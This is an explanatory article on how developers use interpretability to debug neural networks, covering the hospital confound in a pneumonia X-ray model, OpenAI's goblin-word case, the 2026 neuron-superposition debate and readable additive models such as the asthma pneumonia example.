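# How Developers Use Interpretability to Explain and Debug Neural Networks

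## What do developers want to know when a model misbehaves?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia, through a long series of simple calculations. An automatic process called training sets almost all the numbers in those calculations, so even people who know every line of a network's code often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the field of research that looks for ways to explain those answers. A patient or a court may want an explanation as a justification, while developers want one so they can find and fix the cause when their model does something wrong.

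### How training produces a model

The items of information that go into a network are its input variables: the pixels of an image, say, or a patient's age. They pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and (in a very common design) replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b)$$

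The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The result $a$ is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. The activations of one layer feed the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The whole calculation is usually written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters.

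To train the network, developers need examples with the right answers attached, and a loss: a formula whose value grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. They also need the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. Each training step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

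$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Then the step repeats, often many thousands of times.

In a toy example from the tutorial *Neural Network From Scratch*, a network receives the four pixels of a small rectangle, with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, and should output a number near 1 if the rectangle is dark and near 0 if it is light. It outputs 0.7, although a person would call the rectangle light. If, for simplicity, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the loss is the squared error, then the loss is 0.49. The gradient for each weight is 2 × 0.7 × the pixel's value, so the weight on the last pixel gets the largest correction. Training adjusts the four weights without anyone deciding what they should be. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the output to about 0.57 and a second lowers it to about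 0.46, below the halfway point between light and dark.

The same is true of full-size networks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe their training procedure in one paragraph. They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, set the learning rate to 0.01, divided it by ten after each pass through the data that brought no improvement, and stopped after three such passes. The researchers wrote this procedure but not the rule that separates pneumonia from healthy lungs, which exists only as the values of the network's 6,963,081 parameters.

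### Why there is no faulty line to read

If a payroll program deducts too much tax, a developer can trace the calculation to the line with the wrong rate and correct it. A misbehaving network may have no such line. Its multiplications and additions are all correct, and the same code would run if the model worked perfectly. The error lies in the parameter values, usually spread across a great many of them, and a developer can't tell that a weight is wrong by looking at its value.

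*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) warns that training "fails silently", meaning that even ordinary coding mistakes tend to produce no error message. For example, a developer might enlarge a set of images by adding mirrored copies but forget to mirror the labels. The network can still do fairly well, because it can learn to detect a mirrored image and flip its prediction back. Another developer might mean to cap the size of the gradient but cap the loss by mistake, so that training ignores the most unusual examples. In both cases the program runs to the end. The only symptom is a model somewhat worse than it could have been, and the developer has no better model to compare it with.

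Karpathy recommends several checks on the training procedure. With ten equally likely classes, for example, the cross-entropy loss should start at −log(1/10), or about 2.3. A network that receives only zeros should do worse than one that receives the real data, and a large enough network should be able to fit two examples perfectly. These checks catch many errors and are worth running before anything more elaborate, but they cannot reveal what a network has learned from a correct training procedure.

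### Three kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by where they enter. (The experiments they built on this scheme come up later, under explanations by inputs.)

A fault in the data is a defect in the training examples or their labels, even though the training procedure works correctly. For example, every bird in a collection of photographs might appear against a blue sky. A network can lower its loss on these photographs by responding to the sky, and nothing in the training favors the bird. The sky is then a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not when the model is in use.

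A fault in the model is a defect in its parameters. For example, a bug in the code might reset some of the weights to their random starting values after training. The network in use would then differ from the trained one, even though the data and the training were fine.

The remaining kind of misbehavior appears only in use, when inputs differ from those in training. Images, for example, may be prepared differently or come from another population. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a network on X-rays from Stanford and scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.791 on new patients from the Stanford collection and 0.703 on patients from a different collection.

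A developer cannot tell from a drop like that which kind of fault caused it. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier that scored 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. To explore the difference, they retrained and, separately, fine-tuned the model on the second set, added a penalty on large weights, and redrew the original training set 200 times. Each change is in effect a guess about the cause, and each requires at least one new round of training.

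Adebayo and colleagues limit their scheme to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer. They also concede that it may not neatly capture faults with several causes. This second limit matters quite a lot, as the pneumonia network of 2018 shows.

### How a good test score can hide a fault

Developers normally judge a model on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. This helps detect a network that has only memorised its training data, but it is much less likely to reveal a spurious correlation. A pattern found throughout the dataset also appears in the held-out examples, so relying on it raises the model's score.

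Zech and colleagues trained their network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached a high AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. When the researchers scored the two original systems separately, the AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733. A developer would want to know why the model did better on the pooled X-rays than on those from either system alone.

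The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. At those rates, if you pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test set, there is a nearly three in four chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. When the researchers ranked the X-rays by hospital, without using the images, they got an AUC of 0.861.

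A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospitals. Heat maps of the regions that contributed most to its output highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right. This token often looked different from site to site.

The token is only part of the explanation. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they are not direct evidence about the one that detected pneumonia. The hospital network also did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A developer who only painted over the token would very likely not have fixed the fault.

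Zech and colleagues deliberately varied the disease rates in the training data and found better evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital to predict the disease. When 5% of the training patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out X-rays and fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who chose the model with the higher held-out score would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too wide to be due to chance.

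In the scheme above, this is a fault in the data that caused visible errors only when the inputs changed. Testing at an outside hospital exposed the fault, but explaining it took further work, which involves the developer's other questions.

### Four questions

When a model misbehaves, developers want to know why it gave a particular output, what it does in general, which part of the model or training data is responsible, and what change would correct it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a developer might establish that the score for one X-ray depended on the corner of the image and still not know whether this happens for one patient in a thousand or for all of them.

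A recent case involving a language model illustrates all four. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's own account of why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single mention was harmless and of little use to the developers, but counts showed that once GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's answers contained the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, they were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins, a rate per response nearly eighty times that of other responses. The personality's written instructions, which asked for playful language, explained part of this.

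OpenAI looked for the cause in the training. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the answers a model produces. There is therefore no fixed right answer for each example, and the three-part scheme does not strictly apply. For the same task, the developers compared answers with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

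OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, where this reward had never applied. It found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy conversations to ordinary ones, probably with help from later training on text the models had written. The evidence for this spread is weaker than the evidence about the reward, because it rests on two rates rising together.

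To fix the problem, OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so the developers added an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, telling the model to avoid talking about creatures. The instruction suppresses the symptom without changing the model's parameters.

Word counts, comparisons and access to the training records were enough to establish everything in the published account, without looking inside the network. It helped that the word "goblin" is easy to search for, but many faults have no such keyword.

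### Explaining a finished model, or building one that people can read

Where counting fails, developers have two broad options, which *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes. They can train whatever model works best and then apply a method that explains its behaviour. This gives an ex-post, or post-hoc, explanation, such as the heat maps of the X-ray network. Or they can restrict the model's form before training so that people can follow it, which gives a constrained model. One of the simplest kinds is a points system that adds a fixed number of points for each symptom. A more flexible kind adds up a separate curve for each input variable, and a developer can plot and inspect every curve.

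An ex-post explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can be wrong about what the model computes. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation, and convincing if people find it believable. Suppose a heat map highlights the lungs on an X-ray, but the model's score came from the corner of the image. A doctor would find the map convincing because doctors look at the lungs too, but it is unfaithful and will steer the developer away from the fault. A faithful map would highlight the corner, which would look absurd but help the developer find the fault. Kaur and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues against ex-post explanations for high-stakes decisions because they may not represent the model faithfully.

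A constrained model avoids this gap because the developer reads the same model that computes the answer, but the developer can still misread it. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used one tool of each type, watching eleven at work and surveying 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying models even after noticing something suspicious, and also when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants were less prone to this.

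## Why do models become too complex to hold in mind?

Developers can struggle to understand their own network even though they wrote the training code and can look up every parameter. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret. The people it affects may not know how to read code. Or the algorithm may be hard to follow even for an expert with full access, because training adjusts many parameters together until the errors are small, whereas people reason in a few steps about things that mean something to them.

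Secrecy and a lack of technical training are serious obstacles for a patient or a court, but mostly not for developers who work on their own company's model. Developers who build on another company's model may still run into secrecy. Both groups also face the mismatch between how a model is trained and how people reason. Burrell traces this mismatch to what the code does with the training examples, even though the code may be short and clear and a person can look through the examples. She shows this with two models small enough for a beginners' course.

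### A digit recogniser and a spam filter

One of Burrell's models is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. As she describes it, the network receives 64 pixels, passes them to 25 hidden units (units that sit between the input and the output) and has ten outputs, one for each digit. Every pixel has a connection to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to every output. Leaving aside the constants, the number of weights is

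$$64 \times 25 + 25 \times 10 = 1{,}850.$$

The digit-recognition network that Burrell examined has only 1,850 weights, and the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues has more than 3,700 times as many parameters. But even with 1,850 weights, a reader cannot tell from them how the network recognises a 5. Most people who had to write rules for the task would start with parts such as a closed loop, a horizontal bar or a diagonal stroke. Burrell viewed the hidden units' weights as small pictures and found that the units did not divide the task into such parts. The pictures showed only patterns of light and dark that happened to reduce the error.

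When she trained the network a second time, the hidden weights came out different. Some of this difference is harmless. Training starts from random values, and the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves every output the same. Twenty-five units have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orders, so two runs could find the same solution and still have weights that look nothing alike. But this complicates debugging, because a developer who has worked out what the seventh hidden unit does can't assume that the seventh unit will do the same thing when the network is trained again.

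Burrell's other model is a spam filter, and it is much simpler in form. It has a dictionary of 1,899 words and one weight for each. To score an email, it adds up the weights of the words that occur in it:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{1899}x_{1899},$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs and 0 if it does not. An email with a high enough score counts as spam. There are no hidden units, and a developer can sort the whole list from the most suspicious word to the least.

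Burrell tested the filter on a familiar kind of scam email, in which a stranger, traditionally in Nigeria, asks for help moving a fortune out of the country. The word "Nigeria" had a weight close to zero, so it barely affected the score. The word "please" and the mentions of money did affect it, and the email passed the filter once Burrell removed them.

A person recognises this fraud by its story, which was still there, but the filter can't detect a story because it ignores even the order of the words. The near-zero weight on "Nigeria" also has several possible causes. The word may have been rare in the training emails, or equally common in honest ones, or it may have appeared together with other words that already separated the two groups. You can't tell from the weight which of these happened.

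The spam filter is still much less opaque than the digit recogniser. A developer can say exactly why the edited email passed, because the lost weights add up to the drop in the score. That explanation is complete and correct, although most people would be looking for one in terms of fraud.

### Three things "transparent" can mean

Whether the spam filter counts as understandable depends on the standard applied. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton distinguishes three properties that researchers tend to conflate when they call a model transparent.

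A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need a little over two and a half hours to work through one image with Burrell's digit recogniser. At the same pace, using each parameter of the pneumonia network once would take more than a year without a break, and the network uses most of them many times per X-ray.

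Lipton concludes from this definition that a model's transparency depends on its size as well as its type. A linear model with enough input variables, a very long list of rules or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people commonly call linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks not. He also points out that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can differ widely. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions may contain 1,023 questions, but any single case passes through only ten of them. Similarly, an email that contains 60 of the spam filter's 1,899 words requires adding only 60 weights. A person may therefore be able to work out one output by hand and still have little idea of what the model does in general.

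Decomposability instead requires each input variable, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The spam filter seems to meet this requirement, because every weight belongs to a word, but the digit recogniser's hidden units do not. Lipton warns against accepting such explanations too readily, though. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on which other variables the model includes. Suppose old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. If the model has no variable for age, vaccination partly stands in for being old, and its weight may be positive. Adding age may turn the weight negative. A developer who took the weight in the model without age at face value would conclude that the model had learned something absurd about vaccines.

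Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no such guarantee, as the two sets of hidden weights in Burrell's experiment illustrate. This matters most to developers who retrain a model automatically on new data and need to know that the result won't behave strangely.

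### What memory limits imply

Lipton doesn't specify how long a "reasonable time" is and refers only to the limited capacity of human cognition. Psychologists have tried to measure one part of that capacity, immediate memory. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) put it at around seven items. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) argued for about four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

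These numbers don't support a design rule such as "no more than seven variables". The limits apply to chunks, and how much a chunk holds depends on what a person already knows. For example, the letters F, B and I are one chunk for someone who has heard of the agency and three for someone who hasn't. The limits also apply to what people can keep in mind without help, and developers have paper, charts and computers. Remembering a short list is rather different from working with a model, so the experiments described next, in which people use small models, are more direct evidence.

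The limits suggest that a model becomes hard to hold in mind when the effects of its variables depend on one another. If a model adds up separate effects, nobody needs to hold all of them in mind at once. A person can read the effect of age, put it aside, and go on to the effect of blood pressure, and with some patience could get through a hundred variables this way.

### How interactions multiply

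Two input variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a fever adds a little to the predicted risk for a 20-year-old patient and a lot for an 80-year-old. Anyone describing the effect of fever in this model then has to mention age as well.

With $n$ variables, the number of pairs that could interact is $n(n-1)/2$. Eight variables have 28 pairs and 100 variables have 4,950. Nothing restricts interactions to pairs, and the number of groups of three grows faster still:

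| Input variables | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20,708,500 |
| 1,899 | 1,802,151 | 1,139,560,149 |

The last row is the spam filter's dictionary. Burrell's filter has no weights for pairs of words, so "Nigeria" next to "fortune" counts for no more than the two words separately. A filter with weights for pairs might well catch more fraud, but its developers would have up to 1.8 million extra weights to look through.

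Most of these possible interactions will be weak or absent in any real model, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter on algorithms in professions such as medicine and law, similarly argues that if a model predicts breast cancer risk from 500 variables, information about all 500 tells someone practically nothing about why it made a particular prediction. They need to know which few variables mattered for this patient, and those may be different for the next patient.

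Neural networks produce interactions without anyone listing them. Take a unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and let its activation be

$$a = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the activation from 0 to 1 if $x_2$ is 1, but leaves it at 0 if $x_2$ is 0. The effect of one input therefore depends on the other, even though the unit's formula has a separate weight for each input and no term for the pair. A hidden unit in the digit recogniser can combine all 64 pixels like this, and in a deeper network the next layer combines the outputs of many such units. The model stores only the weights, not a list of these interactions.

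### Units with several meanings

A large system can still be understandable. Programmers can work on systems with millions of lines of code because the code is divided into functions, most of which have a name and do one job. Each function is a chunk, in Cowan's terms. If each neuron in a neural network did one recognisable job, developers could study the network the same way, one neuron at a time.

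Early attempts to interpret individual neurons were discouraging. In InceptionV1, a closely studied image model, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

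The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which are patterns of activation across several units. In an illustration from *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, units 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", units 1 and 3 mean "chair", and units 2 and 3 mean "bread", so no unit has a meaning of its own. Three units form only three pairs, so here the network represents no more concepts than it has units. But 100 units form 4,950 pairs, and could in principle represent thousands of concepts.

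Sharing units between concepts causes interference. Suppose each concept adds 1 to both of its units, and a later layer detects a concept by adding up the activations of those two units. When only "cat" is present, the activations are 1, 1 and 0. The sum for "cat" is 2, and the sums for "chair" and "bread" are 1 each, so a threshold of 1.5 gives the right answer. When "cat" and "chair" are both present, the activations are 2, 1 and 1. The sums for "cat" and "chair" are both 3, but the sum for "bread" is 2, the same as when only "bread" is present, so the layer wrongly detects it. The scheme therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is plausible for language because most sentences mention only a few concepts.

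If the superposition hypothesis is right, concepts share a unit because they rarely occur together, not because they have anything in common, so developers learn very little from a list of what a unit responds to. Researchers responded by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The section on language models covers these networks.

### The dispute of October 2026

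On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this was a mistake, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for what he and others saw in InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped create the original picture by co-authoring the work that introduced the cat-and-car neuron as evidence.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow offshoots during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would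 call it an arbitrary mixture.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes another example from the essay. A neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary neuron, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

Examples like these are weak evidence, because a determined person can find a common thread in almost any list. The experiments on image models are stronger. Cammarata changed the architecture of InceptionV1 in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, where almost no neurons had been interpretable before, he now judged 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts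 when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have many neurons that do this. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small model had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. This is good evidence against superposition in that family of models, though the judgements of what counts as interpretable are largely his own.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and reckons that about 70% have just one main meaning. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7%. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, his essay gives about 90% with one main job, another 7% with two related jobs and 2 to 4% that nobody yet understands. (These percentages count "poles". In newer models a neuron can have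 a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and Cammarata judges the two separately.)

The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things, and thezvi makes the same point about the step from 1.7% to 90%. Random sampling can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%, since a sample of 500 leaves an uncertainty of only about four percentage points. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for every neuron and then scored how well it accounted for the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% comes from the project's most generous measure. "Has one main meaning, perhaps with related offshoots" is a much easier standard to meet than either. Cammarata says his percentages depend on how he treats weak activations and what he counts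 as a single thing.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, and calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His other worry, which would apply even if the percentages were right, is that people may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives a fanciful example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something sinister when it fires together with a neuron for socks. As described in the section on interactions, you can know what each of two units does and not know what they do jointly.

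Three studies from November 2026 help to resolve this disagreement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the judgement with tests on a Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted the second model's guesses at its activation on each token (a word or part of a word). For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They also concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

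Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A developer who wanted to correct one false belief would therefore have many neurons to examine, even if each was interpretable.

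The biggest problem is the number of neurons left to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they considered while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%, but inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this still leaves 320 neurons in each layer for every token. The post also measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit on added loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed grows about twentyfold. This is a pseudonymous blog post and nobody seems to have replicated it yet, but the direction of the results is unsurprising.

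The argument is about what Lipton calls decomposability. Cammarata may well be right that most parts of a language model have an intuitive description, and if so, developers have a much better starting point than they thought in 2023. But that would not bring simulatability any closer, because nobody can hold 320 neurons in mind for one layer and one token, however well they are labelled. Cammarata instead expects explanations to constrain one another as more parts are explained, like the answers in a crossword, with software agents doing most of the work.

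### Does a developer need to follow the mechanism at all?

Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who deploy it must have had some reason to think it fit for a purpose, and others can examine that reason. One can understand a system through its design (what its makers wanted it to do, how they built it and why they built it that way) or through its inputs, outputs and effects in the world. We deal with human decision-makers in much the same way, without knowing how their brains work. If a company applies a learning method to a pile of data with no clear idea of what the model should capture, Kroll regards the resulting obscurity as a choice and calls it malpractice. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the related argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the problems people hope to solve with interpretability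 often have other solutions.

Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, so he and Burrell disagree less than one might expect. But he denies that this difficulty excuses anybody. His argument seems right for governance, which is mainly what he is writing about. For example, a hospital can insist that a pneumonia model pass a test on its own patients without following the model's seven million parameters.

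It also holds up better in debugging than one might think. People found the source of OpenAI's goblins and discovered the X-ray network's reliance on the hospital without having to read a network's weights.

One of Kroll's own examples shows where validation is weak. He imagines a credit model that has learned to use the quality of a borrower's clothing, which goes with income but does not make anyone creditworthy, and he says that proper validation should reject it. That is easy if clothing is a column in the data. If the model receives a video of the borrower, nobody chose clothing as an input variable, so someone first has to find out that the model responds to it. The X-ray network posed the same difficulty, since no one had entered the hospital as a variable. Zech and colleagues found the problem because they already suspected that hospitals might matter and designed their tests accordingly.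 Developers without the right suspicion can run many tests and learn only that the model is worse than they hoped. In that situation, a readable model, or a readable part of one, can give them a hint about what to test next, which a test score doesn't.

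## Do models with fewer variables help developers find and correct faults?

Developers get the most direct hints from a model they can read as a whole. Most such models work on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per input variable. People already understand a column such as "age", so they can read the model if its form shows how each column affects the output.

### Penalties, points and short trees

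A sparse linear model is a weighted sum like Burrell's spam filter, but most of its weights are exactly zero. To get one, developers add a charge to the loss for every variable the model uses:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i, f_w(x_i)\big) + \lambda \cdot \#\{j : w_j \neq 0\}$$

The first part is the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each weight that is not zero. If the loss is the share of wrong answers and $\lambda$ is 0.01, a variable stays in the model only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

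Finding the best subset of variables is difficult because even 46 variables have about 70 trillion subsets. A common shortcut is to penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) lists this among the ways to make models readable. The sum is much easier to minimise than the number of variables, and penalising it still sets many weights to exactly zero, although it also shrinks the rest.

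A point score also restricts the weights to small whole numbers. Cynthia Rudin, the critic of ex-post explanations, gives an example in which an algorithm chose both the items and the points. The score predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again within three years:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
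| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests, one for the ordinance and one for his age, so his total $s$ is 3. The formula $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$ converts this to a risk of 88.1%. With the same record, a 30-year-old would score 2 points (73.1%) and a 45-year-old 1 point (50%). A developer can see directly that a third arrest makes no difference to someone who already has two, and that the score does not depend on how serious the latest offence was.

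A short decision tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question. Trees can show interactions between variables openly, for example by including a question about fever only for patients over 65. But each question normally tests a single variable against a cut-off. With a cut-off of 65, patients aged 64 and 66 may get quite different predictions, while patients aged 66 and 90 get the same one. The usual training methods also choose questions one at a time, picking whichever helps most at that step. Rudin warns that the resulting tree may have 200 conditions where five would do.

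Developers can also use a monotonic constraint to set the direction of a variable's effect before training. In credit scoring, for instance, they can guarantee that a higher income raises the score if everything else stays the same. This prevents a class of faults without anyone having to read the model, but only faults the developers anticipated.

### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each variable a curve instead of a single weight:

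$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, $E[y]$ is the probability $p$ of a "yes". The function $g$ usually converts $p$ to log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so that the contributions can sum to any number while the probability stays between 0 and 1. $\beta_0$ is the starting score, and $f_i(x_i)$ is what variable $i$ adds at its current value. If every $f_i$ is a straight line, the result is logistic regression, a standard linear model for probabilities.

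To capture some interactions, developers can add terms for chosen pairs of variables:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Developers can still read each pair as a heat map. The method used in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) first fits the best model without pairs. It then ranks all the pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors, and adds as many of the top-ranked pairs as improve predictions on data held back from training. Newer additive models differ mainly in how they build the curves. Examples listed in *FlagGAM* (2026) include explainable boosting machines, which build the curves from decision trees, and neural additive models, which use a neural network for each variable.

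In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model has one term for each of 46 variables and one for each of ten pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs, so a developer has 56 terms to look through. A patient's score starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to at least about 30%.

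### How asthma came to lower the risk of death

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project that learned if-then rules had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

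Doctors would find the link between asthma and lower risk backwards, but it was real in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 variables recorded that treatment. The low score therefore correctly predicted outcomes for patients with asthma who got the usual care. But the hospitals wanted to use the score to decide who would get that care, so it could have sent people with asthma home, where their risk was much higher. A test on held-out patients would have missed the problem because those patients had received the same care.

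The project team was sure that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew of ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or without the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It also had a negative weight on asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

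The 2015 additive model also learned that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a reader could see this in the second chart. Other charts showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, probably for much the same reason, which the earlier project had not noticed. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and the data turned out to contain no rates between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently entered normal rates as zero, since 91% of the patients had a recorded rate of zero. The model would therefore have no basis for scoring patients at a hospital that recorded a normal pulse as 75, and a developer who has seen the chart can predict this fault before it happens.

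Risk jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether the jumps reflected retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or noise. Even when a model is readable, it takes someone with medical knowledge, and often more data, to tell whether a pattern is a fault or a real effect.

### Editing a term and deleting a variable

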